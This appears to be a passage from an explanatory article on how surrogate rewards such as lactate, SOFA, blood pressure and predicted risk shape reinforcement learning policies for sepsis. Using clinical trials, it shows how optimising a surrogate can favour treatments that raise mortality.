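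Grześ shows what goes wrong when the final potential isn't zero, using an example with two possible endings. One is worth 100 points and has a potential of 10, and the other is worth nothing and has a potential of 1,000. With any discount factor above about 0.1, the shaped total is higher for the worthless ending. The condition also applies to courses that stop after a fixed number of steps. If a study cuts every chart off at 72 hours, the potential has to be zero at that point, even for a patient who is still on a ventilator.

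A lactate reward that met the condition would look odd at first, because it could give a large positive reward when a patient dies. If the potential is −2 times the lactate and there is no discounting, a patient with readings of 4, 3 and 2 before the record ends receives extra rewards of +2, +2 and, on the final move to a potential of zero, +4. A patient with readings of 4, 6 and 9 receives −4, −6 and +18. Both totals are 8. Even if the second patient has just died, 10 of the final 18 points only cancel the earlier penalties, the other 8 match the first patient's total, and the penalty for the death itself remains.

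The shaping adds the same amount to every policy's score for a given group of patients, so a policy that beats clinicians by 3 points under the shaped reward also beats them by 3 points under the mortality reward alone. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that shaping preserves the order of all policies, not just the best one. Bahrpeyma's *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says the classical guarantee is for potentials that stay fixed during training.

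The guarantee applies to any decision problem, including one estimated from hospital records. The AI Clinician used the best policy for such an estimated problem, and adding a lactate potential would have given the same policy, including doses that looked good only because a few patients happened to survive on them. Riachi and colleagues note that a well-chosen potential can reduce the amount of experience that learning requires. That helps an algorithm that is still gathering experience, and it may help a neural network that fits its data imperfectly. But the hospital records are fixed, and a proper potential adds no information about which doses keep patients alive. To learn more from the same records, researchers have to give up the guarantee and assume that a dose that lowers lactate is good even where there are too few recorded deaths to show it.

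### Why the lactate term fails the condition

Raghu's SOFA term is nearly potential-based shaping, with a potential of −0.125 times the SOFA score, but it doesn't multiply the next state's potential by $\gamma$. This omission adds a small penalty at each step for being ill. For a SOFA score of 8, the penalty is 0.01 points with a discount factor of 0.99 and 0.3 points with a factor of 0.7. The reward also never sets the potential to zero at the end of the episode.

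The lactate term has a more serious fault. Without discounting, the changes in any potential add up to zero whenever the patient returns to the starting state. Once tanh is applied to each change, they may not, because one large change counts for less than several small changes of the same total size.

| Lactate at successive steps | Sum of lactate rewards |
|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0 |
| 2, 5, 4, 3, 2 | +2.58 |
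| 2, 3, 4, 5, 2 | −2.58 |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | +4.57 |
| 4, 4, 4, 1 | +1.99 |

In the second row, lactate jumps by 3 and then falls by 1 three times. The jump subtracts 1.99 points, and each fall adds 1.52. Lactate ends where it started, but the net reward is about 2.6, before discounting and before subtracting 0.1 for four unchanged SOFA scores. The stable patient in the first row gets no reward. As in the bicycle example, a policy could collect reward by repeating a cycle, here by letting lactate shoot up and then bringing it down slowly.

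Raghu's charts cover at most 72 hours, or eighteen steps, which limits the gain to four such cycles worth about 10 points in all. That is a third of the difference between the rewards for survival and death. It is also hard to see how a doctor could deliberately produce the cycles with fluid and vasopressors, so the loophole itself probably matters less here than it did for the bicycle.

The last two rows show a problem more likely to arise in practice. Both patients' lactate falls from 4 to 1 over three steps, yet one course earns more than twice as much as the other. The second patient might have recovered suddenly, or the doctors might have skipped two blood tests. Laboratory values arrive less often than vital signs, and researchers commonly carry the last result forward until a new one comes in. Under this formula, more frequent testing increases both the reward for a recovery and the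 penalty for a deterioration. Shorter steps have a similar effect. A steady two-unit fall over four hours earns 1.93 points over one four-hour step but 3.05 over two two-hour steps.

An algorithm that chooses only fluid and vasopressor doses doesn't directly control when the laboratory measures lactate. Riachi and colleagues warn that if it also ordered blood tests, it might avoid those that could reveal a worsening infection.

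Riachi and colleagues list Raghu's reward among those that don't follow the potential-based form. That is a fair criticism of a team whose stated aim was survival. It would be weaker against researchers who valued fewer hours of organ failure for their own sake, since they would want the reward to change which policy is best.

### Predicted risk as a reward

Researchers can avoid setting a price for each measurement by having a statistical model combine them into one predicted risk of death. Peng, Ding and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Sepsis Treatment Strategies by Combining Deep and Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning*, did this with 15,415 patients, 1,880 of whom died. They trained a small neural network to predict death from the patient's current measurements, and it was right 73.1% of the time on test data. The reward is the fall in the predicted *log-odds* of death:

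$$r_t = L(o_t) - L(o_{t+1}), \qquad L(o) = \log\frac{f(o)}{1-f(o)}$$

Here $o$ stands for the measurements and $f(o)$ for the predicted probability of death. The printed formula contains an extra factor of $f(o')$, the predicted risk at the next step, which doesn't match the description in the text. There is no separate final reward for survival or death.

Without discounting, the intermediate terms cancel here too, and the rewards sum to the log-odds of death at the start minus the log-odds at the end. A policy therefore scores well if the patient's last recorded measurements look like those of someone who will live. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Peng and colleagues used, low risk along the way also raises the score slightly.

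This is close in form to a potential, and Riachi and colleagues suggest using predicted mortality as one. But Peng's version has no mortality reward to shape. If the final potential were zero, as the theorem requires, every course from a given starting point would earn the same total, and the algorithm would have nothing to learn. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) describes the same effect in problems where only reaching a single goal is rewarded, and deliberately keeps final potentials nonzero to speed up learning. For Peng and colleagues, the final prediction is the entire objective. They say they optimised low predicted risk because they could not reliably evaluate policies on mortality.

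Rewards based on log-odds can be nearly equal for very different reductions in risk. A fall in predicted risk from 30% to 20% earns 0.54 points and would save ten patients in a hundred, while a fall from 5% to 3% earns 0.53 points and would save two. Peng and colleagues chose log-odds because the predicted probabilities vary over a fairly small range, and log-odds do spread them out.

Rewarding lower log-odds of death can also make the worse of two treatments look better. Suppose one treatment leaves every patient with a 20% risk of death, while another leaves half of them at 1% and the other half at 60%. The average log-odds are −1.39 for the first and −2.10 for the second, so the second gets the higher reward. But its average risk is 30.5%, so about ten more patients in every hundred would die than under the first.

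Riachi and colleagues raise a different objection, which would apply even to a perfect predictor. The network learned from patients whom clinicians went on to treat. When it gives a 15% risk to someone with a blood pressure of 50, that figure reflects the treatment doctors usually give such a patient over the following hours. Under a policy that treated the patient differently, the risk for the same measurements could be 40%. The further a new policy departs from current practice, the less reliably the predictor can score it.

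Treatments can distort the predictions more directly. Peng and colleagues included the vasopressor dose in their list of patient attributes. If their predictor used the dose, it probably learned to associate high doses with death, because doctors give them to the sickest patients. Lowering the dose would then lower the predicted risk at once, even if the patient still needed the drug.

Parbhoo, Gottesman and colleagues (2018), in *Improving counterfactual reasoning with kernelised dynamic mixing models*, used a similar prediction but penalised the log-odds themselves at every step instead of the change, which makes the timing of improvement matter. Suppose two patients both start at a 40% risk and end at 10% three steps later, but one improves in the first step and the other in the last. Undiscounted, Peng's reward gives both courses 1.79 points. Parbhoo's total penalty is 3.6 lower for the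 early recovery, because the log-odds at intermediate steps don't cancel out. Doctors would surely prefer the early recovery too, though how much weight to give that preference is again a matter of judgement. Parbhoo and colleagues remark that there is relatively little clinical literature on what sepsis treatment should optimise.

### Rewards that a drug earns by construction

Blood pressure is the most tempting surrogate in septic shock because doctors already treat to a blood pressure target. It is also the surrogate that vasopressors control most directly, and they raise it whether or not more oxygen reaches the tissues. If the reward rises with mean arterial pressure, a high score confirms only that vasopressors raise blood pressure, and the policy with the highest score may be the one that gives the highest dose. Trials have found treatments that improved a measurement but harmed patients.

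SOFA has the opposite bias. The invented patient's score rose by three points because she was given norepinephrine. If her doctors had stopped the drug after four hours and her pressure had collapsed to 50, her score would have improved by three points until another organ started to fail, and a reward based on changes in SOFA would have been positive immediately.

Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026), in *MedGym*, show how designers now try to manage these effects. *MedGym* is a set of simulated patients for testing algorithms. One version covers acute hypotension, meaning a MAP below 65, and builds on synthetic records of 3,910 intensive care stays. At each moment, its reward is

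$$b = r_{\text{MAP}} - 0.8\,u^2 - 0.5\max(0,\ \text{Lac}-2)$$

where $u$ is the vasopressor dose as a fraction of the maximum. The blood pressure term $r_{\text{MAP}}$ equals 1 anywhere between 65 and 80 mm Hg and falls off on both sides, down to a floor of −2. Because it is flat in the middle, a patient at 80 earns no more than one at 65, and the extra drug costs something. The designers say that the flat top "removes the maximum-dose optimum" of a reward that simply rises with pressure.

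This is a real improvement, but the reward still fixes how large a dose a given rise in blood pressure justifies. At a MAP of 56, the blood pressure term is 0.48, so reaching 65 adds 0.52. With everything else equal, that justifies any dose up to about 80% of the maximum. At a MAP of 60, reaching 65 adds only 0.16, which justifies up to about 45%. Doctors would like to know whether a patient with a MAP of 60 is better off with nearly half the maximum dose, but an answer is already built into this reward.

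Average pressure can also be misleading. The policy that the team trained for all patients together, with treatment decisions at fixed intervals, achieved a mean MAP of 78 in ten test patients, well within the target zone, but their pressure was at or above 65 only 53% of the time.

*MedGym*'s sepsis version has 770 patient models and uses a different reward, the negative of a smoothed SOFA score with a further penalty on the vasopressor dose. SOFA's circulation score already depends on that dose, so the reward penalizes the drug twice. Lactate is not in the reward but serves as a safety check, with a limit of 4 mmol/L. Keeping it separate makes conflicts between lactate and the reward visible. When the team let policies trained on groups of similar patients choose the timing of their decisions, the average SOFA score improved from 7.23 to 7.16, but the share of time with safe lactate fell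 from 91% to 88%. These differences are small compared with the variation between patients.

The simulator's hand-written equations seem to provide no reason to give a vasopressor. Blood pressure is not among the six measurements that describe a simulated sepsis patient. The equations let vasopressors raise lactate and reduce urine output, while fluid does the reverse, so they make fluid look helpful and vasopressors look harmful. Any benefit from a vasopressor has to come from a neural network that corrects the equations, and each patient's network learns from that patient's own record. That record contains one sequence of doses and what followed. As Wang, Kawano and colleagues acknowledge, a simulator that matches it may still be wrong about how the patient would have responded to other doses.

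## When has improving a surrogate failed or harmed patients?

Every surrogate reward rests on the assumption that a treatment which improves the measurement also helps the patient. The usual evidence for this is that patients with better measurements survive more often. In the Boston database used to train the AI Clinician, 3% of patients who needed vasopressors for six hours or more kept their MAP above 65 throughout intensive care, and they died less often than the others, according to an abstract in *38th International Symposium on Intensive Care and Emergency Medicine* (2018). But these patients were not randomly assigned to have a higher blood pressure. Randomised trials test the effect of deliberately improving a measurement, and in several of them the group with the better measurement had more deaths.

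### How a drug can correct blood pressure and raise mortality

Suppose that 20% of patients with septic shock die if their MAP is in range and 40% if it isn't. With current treatment, 60% of patients are in range, so overall mortality is

$$0.60\times 20\% + 0.40\times 40\% = 28\%$$

A new drug brings 90% of patients into range. Judging by blood pressure alone, researchers would expect mortality to fall to

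$$0.90\times 20\% + 0.10\times 40\% = 22\%$$

But the drug also reduces blood supply to the gut and heart, which kills another 12 in every 100 patients, whatever their blood pressure, and raises mortality to 34%.

A reward of one point for each patient in range would rise from an average of 0.60 to 0.90. Under a reward based on predicted risk, like the one Peng and colleagues used, the drug could appear to save six patients in a hundred. Deaths among the treated patients wouldn't reveal the mistake either, because 32% of those in range die, compared with 52% of those out of range, so normal blood pressure is still associated with survival. The harm is visible only in a comparison with patients who didn't get the drug.

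Statisticians call this the *surrogate paradox*. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* defines it as a case where a treatment improves the surrogate and a better surrogate is associated with a better outcome, but the treatment makes the outcome worse.

A surrogate can also mislead when the drug does no direct harm. Suppose low blood pressure is only a sign of severe infection, and correcting it doesn't change anyone's chance of survival. The drug then moves 30 of every 100 patients into range, but each of them still has a 40% risk of death. Overall mortality stays at 28%, while mortality among patients in range rises from 20% to 27% because sicker patients have joined them.

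### What would validate a surrogate

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed criteria for deciding when a surrogate can replace the real outcome. The treatment must affect both, and the two must be related. The most demanding criterion is that, once the surrogate is known, the treatment provides no further information about the outcome:

$$P(\text{death}\mid S,Z)=P(\text{death}\mid S)$$

Here $S$ is the surrogate and $Z$ is the treatment. The invented drug fails this test because a patient in range has a 32% risk of death with the drug and a 20% risk without it.

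The criterion is clear but hard to apply. In *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022) explain that it is difficult to estimate what share of a treatment's effect on survival passes through the surrogate, and that the methods for doing so need untestable assumptions. They add that Prentice's criteria haven't led to convincing claims that any surrogate is valid.

Thomas Fleming and David DeMets drew wider attention to the problem in 1996 with a paper on whether surrogate endpoints were misleading researchers. Buyse and colleagues quote their best-known line, "a correlate does not a surrogate make." Fleming and DeMets described several ways a surrogate can fail. For example, a disease may cause death through a pathway that doesn't involve the surrogate, or a drug may have effects unrelated to the disease.

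Buyse and colleagues recommend separating two kinds of evidence. *Individual-level* surrogacy means that patients with a better surrogate have better outcomes, which researchers can check in any set of hospital records. *Trial-level* surrogacy means that treatments which improve the surrogate more also improve the outcome more. To check this, researchers need a collection of randomised trials, and they plot each treatment's effect on the outcome against its effect on the surrogate. The coefficient of determination, $R^2$, is the share of the variation in the effects on the outcome that the effects on the surrogate explain.

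A surrogate can do very well on individual-level evidence and fail at trial level. Some patients with breast cancer receive drugs before surgery, and doctors call it a complete response if the surgeon then finds no remaining invasive tumour. An analysis of 12 trials with 11,955 patients found that those with a complete response had less than half the rate of relapse or death of those without one. But the trial-level $R^2$ was 0.03, meaning that how much a treatment raised the rate of complete response barely predicted how much it delayed relapse.

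Buyse and colleagues give three explanations for such gaps. Two are in the invented example: direct effects of the treatment and underlying differences between patients. The third is that doctors react to the surrogate. If a patient's lactate stays high, doctors may look for an abscess or change the antibiotic. When these steps save lives, a treatment that lowers lactate less may have the same mortality as one that lowers it more.

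Almost all the evidence for the surrogate rewards in sepsis is individual-level, meaning that it relates a patient's measurements to that patient's outcome. Even if a network accurately predicts death from today's lactate and blood pressure, we can't use it to determine which of two doses will save more patients.

### Two drugs that did what they promised

Cardiologists in the 1980s knew that heart-attack survivors with frequent extra beats from the ventricles were more likely to die suddenly, and they had drugs that suppressed those beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) enrolled patients whose extra beats had already been suppressed by a drug, then randomly assigned them to stay on it or take a placebo. Over an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs encainide and flecainide died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo. The drugs had improved the surrogate in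 every patient before the trial began, so a policy rewarded for suppressing extra beats would have kept all of them on the drugs.

In septic shock, the closest parallel is the drug 546C88, which blocks the enzyme that produces nitric oxide. The body makes too much nitric oxide during sepsis, and the excess relaxes blood vessels, so blocking the enzyme seemed a good way to restore blood pressure. *Bench to bedside review* reports that early trials confirmed the drug raised blood pressure.

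The large trial ran from June 1997 to April 1998. *Association of arterial blood pressure and vasopressor load with septic shock mortality* describes it as an international, double-blind, placebo-controlled trial of 797 patients who either had a MAP below 70 despite fluids or needed a vasopressor to stay above that level. It ended early because 59% of patients on the drug had died by day 28, against 49% on placebo. The review *Therapeutic Strategies for High-Dose Vasopressor-Dependent Shock* attributes most of the extra deaths to failure of the heart and circulation, possibly because the drug narrowed blood vessels too much. A reward that rose with MAP would have favoured the drug, most strongly in the patients whose vessels narrowed most.

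The same review describes a later trial of the compound in 398 patients with cardiogenic shock, in which the heart pumps too weakly. The compound again raised blood pressure but didn't help the patients, and the investigators stopped the trial early because a benefit had become unlikely.

### Aiming for a higher blood pressure

546C88 was a new drug with a new mechanism. Trials of blood pressure targets are more relevant to an algorithm that doses norepinephrine, because they use familiar drugs and change only the dose.

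SEPSISPAM, a French trial published in 2014, compared a MAP target of 80 to 85 with one of 65 to 70 in 776 patients with septic shock. By day 28, 36.6% of the high-target group and 34.0% of the low-target group had died, a difference that chance could easily explain. The high target caused more atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, but patients with long-standing high blood pressure needed less dialysis with it, as the research-priorities paper *The surviving sepsis campaign* notes. A reward for a higher MAP would have favoured the high target, as would a reward for sparing the kidneys in patients with long-standing high blood pressure.

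The 65 Trial tested the opposite change in British patients aged 65 and over. Doctors accepted a MAP of 60 to 65 in one group to give less vasopressor, and gave usual care in the other. Average MAP was 66.7 in the first group and 72.6 in the second. At 90 days, 41.0% of the first group and 43.8% of the second had died, according to *Association between different MAP levels and 30-day mortality in sepsis patients*. A reward based on MAP would have favoured usual care, which had slightly more deaths, though again the difference could be due to chance.

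The OPTPRESS trial had a much more worrying result. *Efficacy of targeting high mean arterial pressure for older patients with septic shock* (Endo, Yamakawa and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, which included 518 patients aged 65 and over in 29 Japanese hospitals. It used the same two blood pressure targets as SEPSISPAM for up to 72 hours. Two thirds of older people in Japan have high blood pressure, so there was reason to think they might need a higher target. The protocol added vasopressin early to limit the side effects of norepinephrine.

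By day 90, 39.3% of the high-target group and 28.6% of the low-target group had died. Patients in the high-target group also spent fewer days free of dialysis and ventilators, and the higher target didn't help even those with a history of high blood pressure. The investigators stopped enrolling after an interim analysis suggested harm. A reward that rose with MAP would have favored the high target despite the additional deaths. *MedGym*'s reward would probably have favored the low target, because it is flat between 65 and 80 and also penalizes use of the drug. A lactate reward would have favored the low target too, since lactate fell by 40% over the first day in that group and by 31% in the high-target group, though that difference may be due to chance.

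The records of OPTPRESS's own patients would also have been misleading without randomisation. *Association between time to target mean arterial pressure and 90-day mortality in septic shock* (Yokoyama, Hayasaka and colleagues, 2026) re-analysed the trial as if it were an observational study. After adjustment for age, organ failure, lactate and other factors, patients who spent more of the first day below a MAP of 65, 70 or 80 were more likely to die. An algorithm trained on these records might well learn to recommend raising every patient's MAP above 80, although the trial's randomised comparison had shown that aiming for 80 or more increased mortality.

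The likely explanation is that blood pressure is hardest to raise in the sickest patients. All eighteen patients in the re-analysis who never reached their target died. *Is arterial hypotension the real enemy in septic shock or is it just cosmetic?* (Wieruszewski and Jozwiak, 2026), an editorial on these results, treats slow recovery of blood pressure as a marker of severe shock. It adds that MAP may not show whether enough oxygen is reaching the tissues.

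It is less clear how far the OPTPRESS result applies elsewhere. SEPSISPAM used the same targets and found no clear harm. *What place for pragmatic RCTs in intensive care?* suggests that the results may have differed because the Japanese high-target group in OPTPRESS received too much vasopressor, especially vasopressin. Long and Gottlieb (2026), in *Higher Versus Lower Mean Arterial Blood Pressure Targets in Vasodilatory Shock*, summarise a meta-analysis of four trials with 3,873 patients. Higher targets raised the relative risk of death within 28 days by about 10% (confidence interval 1% to 19%), but the increase at 90 days was not statistically significant. They consider the evidence low-certainty because doctors in SEPSISPAM and a smaller trial often departed from the assigned target, and because OPTPRESS may overstate the harm after stopping early. They also caution that the 65 Trial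 supplied nearly two thirds of the patients and that its "higher" group simply received usual care.

### New vasopressors with better numbers

Selepressin raises blood pressure through a different receptor from norepinephrine, and its developers hoped it would also make blood vessels less leaky. In *Effect of Selepressin vs Placebo on Ventilator- and Vasopressor-Free Days*, Laterre, Berry and colleagues (2019) report a blinded trial in which 562 patients received selepressin and 266 received a placebo. Both groups could also receive norepinephrine.

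Selepressin improved almost every early measurement but did not reduce mortality. Over the first six hours, average MAP was 74 mm Hg with selepressin and 70 mm Hg with placebo, and patients on selepressin needed about 40% less norepinephrine. They also produced more urine on the first day and had better cardiovascular SOFA scores over the first two days. Mortality at 90 days was 40.6% with selepressin and 39.4% with placebo, and both groups spent about the same number of days alive and free of ventilators and vasopressors.

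An agent rewarded for improving MAP, improving the SOFA circulation score or reducing norepinephrine would have chosen selepressin. Part of the improvement in SOFA may come from the scoring rules. The trial counted any dose of selepressin as three points, while all but low doses of norepinephrine count as four. A patient who switched from more than a low dose of norepinephrine to selepressin would therefore improve by a point even if their blood pressure stayed the same.

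*Adjunctive terlipressin versus placebo in the treatment of refractory septic shock* (Xiang and Pan, 2025) summarises a smaller trial of terlipressin, a longer-acting relative of vasopressin. At a single hospital, 130 patients who already needed high doses of norepinephrine received terlipressin or a placebo. Patients counted as stabilised if their MAP reached 65 within six hours on a low total dose of norepinephrine and similar drugs. This happened in 22.7% of patients on terlipressin and 9.4% on placebo. (The summary also gives a ratio of 1.53 between the two, which doesn't match those percentages.) The difference had disappeared by 24 hours, and 28-day mortality was about the same in both groups.

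A blood pressure reward with four-hour steps would have credited terlipressin with the early success. Because the return sums the rewards from every step, that credit would have remained after the advantage disappeared, unless the later steps were worse than with placebo.

### Oxygen, glucose and lactate

Blood oxygen, like blood pressure, has misled intensive care doctors. Patients with acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), in which inflamed lungs fill with fluid, need a ventilator. Doctors used to set it to deliver large breaths, which kept blood oxygen up. In 2000 the ARDS Network published a trial in 861 patients that compared breaths of 12 mL per kilogram of predicted body weight with breaths of 6 mL per kilogram. On the first and third days, the large-breath group had higher blood oxygen relative to the oxygen supplied. But 39.8% of that group died, compared with 31.0% of the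 small-breath group, probably because large breaths overstretch the lungs. An algorithm rewarded for early oxygenation would have chosen the large breaths.

High blood sugar is common in critical illness and is associated with higher mortality. In 2001, a trial in a Belgian surgical intensive care unit found that using insulin to keep glucose in the normal range reduced deaths there from 8.0% to 4.6%, and many hospitals adopted the practice. NICE-SUGAR tested it in 6,104 patients from a range of hospitals. Doctors aimed for 4.5 to 6.0 mmol/L in one group and 10.0 or less in the other. The tight target lowered glucose, but 27.5% of that group had died by day 90, against 24.9% of the other. Dangerously low glucose occurred in 6.8% of the tight-target group and 0.5% of the other.

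A reward for normal glucose would have favoured the harmful arm, though one with a heavy enough penalty for low readings might not have. Validating a surrogate in one trial at one hospital may also not be enough. The Belgian researchers had measured deaths as well as glucose, but their result was wrong for other patients.

ANDROMEDA-SHOCK, published in 2019, is the best test of lactate as a treatment target. Lactate is the main surrogate in Raghu's reward. Doctors treated 424 patients with septic shock for eight hours, aiming for one of two goals. In one group, they aimed to bring lactate down to normal or by at least 20% every two hours. In the other, they aimed for a normal *capillary refill time*, which is how long colour takes to return to a fingertip after a doctor presses on it. By day 28, 43.4% of the lactate group and 34.9% of the capillary refill group had died, a difference that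 just missed statistical significance.

An algorithm rewarded for lowering lactate would pursue the same goal as doctors in the lactate group, whose patients received more fluid and, if anything, did worse. That is plausible, because extra fluid doesn't help when lactate is high for reasons other than poor circulation. A reward based on SOFA would have favoured the group treated by capillary refill, whose scores were about a point lower after three days.

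ANDROMEDA-SHOCK-2, published in 2025, compared treatment guided by capillary refill and tailored to each patient with usual care. Its main outcome ranked patients first by survival, then by time on life support and time in hospital. The tailored treatment did better on this combined measure, but David, Leone and colleagues (2026), in *Innovation in sepsis trials*, point out that mortality alone did not differ meaningfully and that the gain came mostly from days free of life support. A capillary refill reward would have favoured the tailored treatment, which would have been a reasonable choice here. The trial provides less evidence about lactate, because the comparison group didn't have a lactate target.

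### Harm and the absence of benefit

These results differ in strength. The table gives the extra deaths per hundred patients in the arm that would have scored higher on a surrogate reward. A minus sign means fewer deaths.

| Trial | Reward on | Arm it favours | Extra deaths per 100 patients in that arm (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAST | Fewer extra heartbeats | Encainide or flecainide | 4.8 (2.5 to 7.2) |
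| 546C88 | Higher MAP | 546C88 | 10 (3 to 17) |
| ARDS Network | Early oxygenation | Large breaths | 8.8 (2.4 to 15.3) |
| NICE-SUGAR | Normal glucose | Tight control | 2.6 (0.4 to 4.8) |
| OPTPRESS | Higher MAP | Target of 80–85 | 10.7 (2.6 to 18.9) |
| SEPSISPAM | Higher MAP | Target of 80–85 | 2.6 (−4.1 to 9.3) |
| 65 Trial | Higher MAP | Usual care | 2.9 (−1.1 to 6.8) |
| SEPSIS-ACT (selepressin) | Higher MAP, less norepinephrine | Selepressin | 1.1 (−6.5 to 8.8) |
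| ANDROMEDA-SHOCK | Falling lactate | Lactate-guided treatment | 8.5 (−1.2 to 18.2) |

The intervals for CAST, 546C88 and SEPSISPAM are simple calculations from the death rates. The interval for the 65 Trial comes from *A Machine-Learning Approach for Estimating Subgroup- and Individual-Level Treatment Effects*.

In the first five trials, the whole interval lies above zero, so the arm with the better surrogate did more harm. The size of the harm is less certain in trials that stopped early, because trials tend to stop when the difference happens to look large. OPTPRESS, for example, stopped before reaching its planned 836 patients.

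The other four show no detected benefit, which is a weaker finding. The selepressin trial's results are compatible with anything from six fewer deaths per hundred patients to eight more. The effect of terlipressin is even less certain, with results compatible with anything from a third fewer deaths to almost a third more. Neither trial proves that raising blood pressure with these drugs is useless. But if a policy scored higher on MAP because it used them, the higher score would not be evidence that it improved survival.

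### Surrogates that held up

Some surrogates do predict a treatment's effect on survival. In a type of early breast cancer that responds to antibodies against the protein HER2, researchers can use disease-free survival, the time until the cancer returns or the patient dies, in place of overall survival. Buyse and colleagues report a trial-level $R^2$ of 0.85 for this surrogate, from eight trials with 21,480 patients. A fifth of these patients relapse or die within about six years, and a fifth die within about thirteen, so using the surrogate could halve the wait for a new drug. Buyse and colleagues list similar successes in colon cancer, stomach cancer and melanoma.

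Even these surrogates, which are much closer to death than a lactate reading is, can become unreliable. In advanced bowel cancer, time until the tumour grows was an almost perfect surrogate for survival in ten older trials, with an $R^2$ of 0.98. A later analysis of 22 trials found an $R^2$ of only 0.46. Buyse and colleagues suggest that better treatments after the tumour has grown may weaken the link. They also warn that a surrogate validated on older drugs may fail for a drug that works in a new way.

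Regulators accept some surrogates conditionally, without trial-level proof. The US Food and Drug Administration lets a breast cancer drug reach patients early if it raises the rate of complete response, but demands evidence of long-term benefit before full approval. Buyse and colleagues call this position statistically ambiguous but defensible in practice. In sepsis, the European Medicines Agency accepts a change in organ-failure scores as an endpoint for exploratory trials, according to *The SOFA score*. In both cases the surrogate helps to decide which treatments deserve further study, and later trials can still correct a mistake. A hospital that put a policy trained on surrogates straight into use would skip those later trials.

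### SOFA as a trial endpoint

SOFA is a better surrogate than MAP or lactate because it covers six organ systems, and organ failure is bad for a patient even if it isn't fatal. Using it as the endpoint also allows much smaller trials. de Grooth, Geenen and colleagues (2017), in *SOFA and mortality endpoints in randomized controlled trials*, calculate that a trial needs 110 patients per group to detect a difference of one SOFA point.

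An analysis of 87 randomised trials in intensive care examined whether treatments that improve SOFA also reduce deaths. Differences in SOFA explained 32% of the variation in the effect on mortality in the 25 trials that reported the change in score from the start, but only 3% in the 58 trials that reported the score on a fixed day. In those 58 trials, many treatments improved one outcome while worsening the other.

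This supports rewarding the change in SOFA, as *TECM* does, over rewarding its level. The gap between 32% and 3% is odd, though, because randomisation gives both groups about the same average starting score, so the difference between them on day five should be similar whether or not researchers subtract that score. De Grooth and colleagues tried adjusting the fixed-day results for starting differences, and the fit didn't improve. The two sets of trials may have differed in other ways, and 25 trials, most of them probably small, are not many.

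Their estimate of the difference in mortality per SOFA point also seems too high. They say that one point corresponds to an odds ratio for death of 2, but they measured that ratio per standard deviation of SOFA, which was 2.64 points. The odds ratio per point is therefore about 1.3, so a one-point reduction would lower a mortality of 30% to about 25%, not 18%. That would still be a large benefit if it were reliable, and a trial would need more than 1,000 patients per group to detect it by counting deaths.

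Deaths make SOFA hard to use. If a trial stops scoring patients when they die, its average score can improve because the sickest have dropped out. De Grooth and colleagues suggest giving the dead the maximum score of 24 or carrying their last score forward. A reward that subtracts the SOFA score at each step, with no separate penalty for death, can similarly rate death above recovery. A patient who dies after two steps with scores of 15 loses 30 points, while one who recovers over ten steps with an average score of 5 loses 50.

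Later work has mostly added individual-level evidence. For example, *The early change of SOFA score as a prognostic marker of 28-day sepsis mortality* proposes a 25% fall in SOFA as an early surrogate for survival because patients with such a fall died less often in two cohorts. But the same pattern would appear if those patients were going to survive anyway.

David and colleagues make the best case for using SOFA, citing ImmunoSep, a European trial that gave one drug to patients with an overactive immune response and another to those with a suppressed one. SOFA fell by at least 1.4 points by day nine in 35.1% of treated patients and 17.9% of the placebo group. David and colleagues argue that a trial of that size would have missed this benefit if it had only counted deaths, because frailty, other illnesses and decisions to withdraw treatment also affect mortality. They are right that finding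 no difference in mortality would have proved little. But it is still unknown whether the treatment saves lives, and the 1.4-point threshold came partly from a correlation between SOFA and mortality in earlier trials.

### Why an optimiser strains a surrogate more than a drug does

A drug company usually brings one drug to a trial and chooses it for many reasons besides its effect on the surrogate. A reinforcement learning algorithm compares every available action and chooses the one that raises the reward most, so any flaw in a surrogate reward matters more.

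Suppose each treatment changes the surrogate by $B+N$. The part $B$ reflects real recovery, while $N$ is change in the number alone, as when a drug raises blood pressure without getting more oxygen to the tissues. Suppose also that each unit of $N$ does $k$ units of harm, so the patient's real gain is $B-kN$. If $B$ and $N$ vary independently across treatments, with normal distributions centred on zero and variances $\sigma_B^2$ and $\sigma_N^2$, the expected gain from a treatment that improves the surrogate by $s$ is

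$$\mathbb{E}\left[B-kN \mid B+N=s\right] = s\,\frac{\sigma_B^2-k\sigma_N^2}{\sigma_B^2+\sigma_N^2}$$

If $\sigma_B=1$, $\sigma_N=2$ and $k=0.5$, the fraction is −0.2, so larger improvements in the surrogate go with more harm. A treatment chosen without regard to the surrogate does no harm on average. Using the surrogate to choose the better of two treatments causes an average of 0.25 units of harm, and using it to choose the best of 25 causes 0.88. With $k=0.1$ the fraction is positive, and choosing the best of 25 brings an average gain of 0.53. Searching more treatments amplifies whatever relation holds between the surrogate and benefit across treatments. Almost nobody has measured this trial-level relation for sepsis rewards.

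In practice the search covers far more than 25 options, because a policy chooses again every few hours and can adapt each choice to the patient's state. The search also relies on estimates, so it can select rare actions that seemed to lower lactate only by luck, as happened with rare treatments under the mortality reward. The algorithm considers only what is in the reward, whereas the NICE-SUGAR investigators recorded deaths and low glucose as well as the surrogate, so they could see that the treatment was harmful.

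Researchers can bar actions that doctors rarely take, as Sun and Tang do. This should exclude extreme ways of improving the surrogate, but it wouldn't necessarily have prevented the harm in OPTPRESS. The median patient in the high-target group received 15.6 mg of norepinephrine, and the median course of vasopressors lasted 65 hours. For someone who weighs 50 kg, that averages about 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute, which is a common dose.

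## What can be inferred from the treatments clinicians chose?

Researchers who build a surrogate reward have to decide how many SOFA points a unit of lactate is worth. Doctors make similar trade-offs when they treat patients, but they don't write down a number. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to estimate those numbers from the treatments doctors chose.

### From recorded doses to a reward

The procedure has four steps:

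1. Divide the records into states and actions, as for any other method.
2. Estimate how patients change, meaning how likely each next state is after each action.
3. Choose a class of candidate rewards, such as one point for a MAP in range minus some unknown price for each litre of fluid.
4. Search that class for the reward that makes the recorded actions optimal, or at least likely.

The search for a reward is slow because the algorithm has to solve an ordinary reinforcement learning problem to get new Q-values each time it changes the candidate reward.

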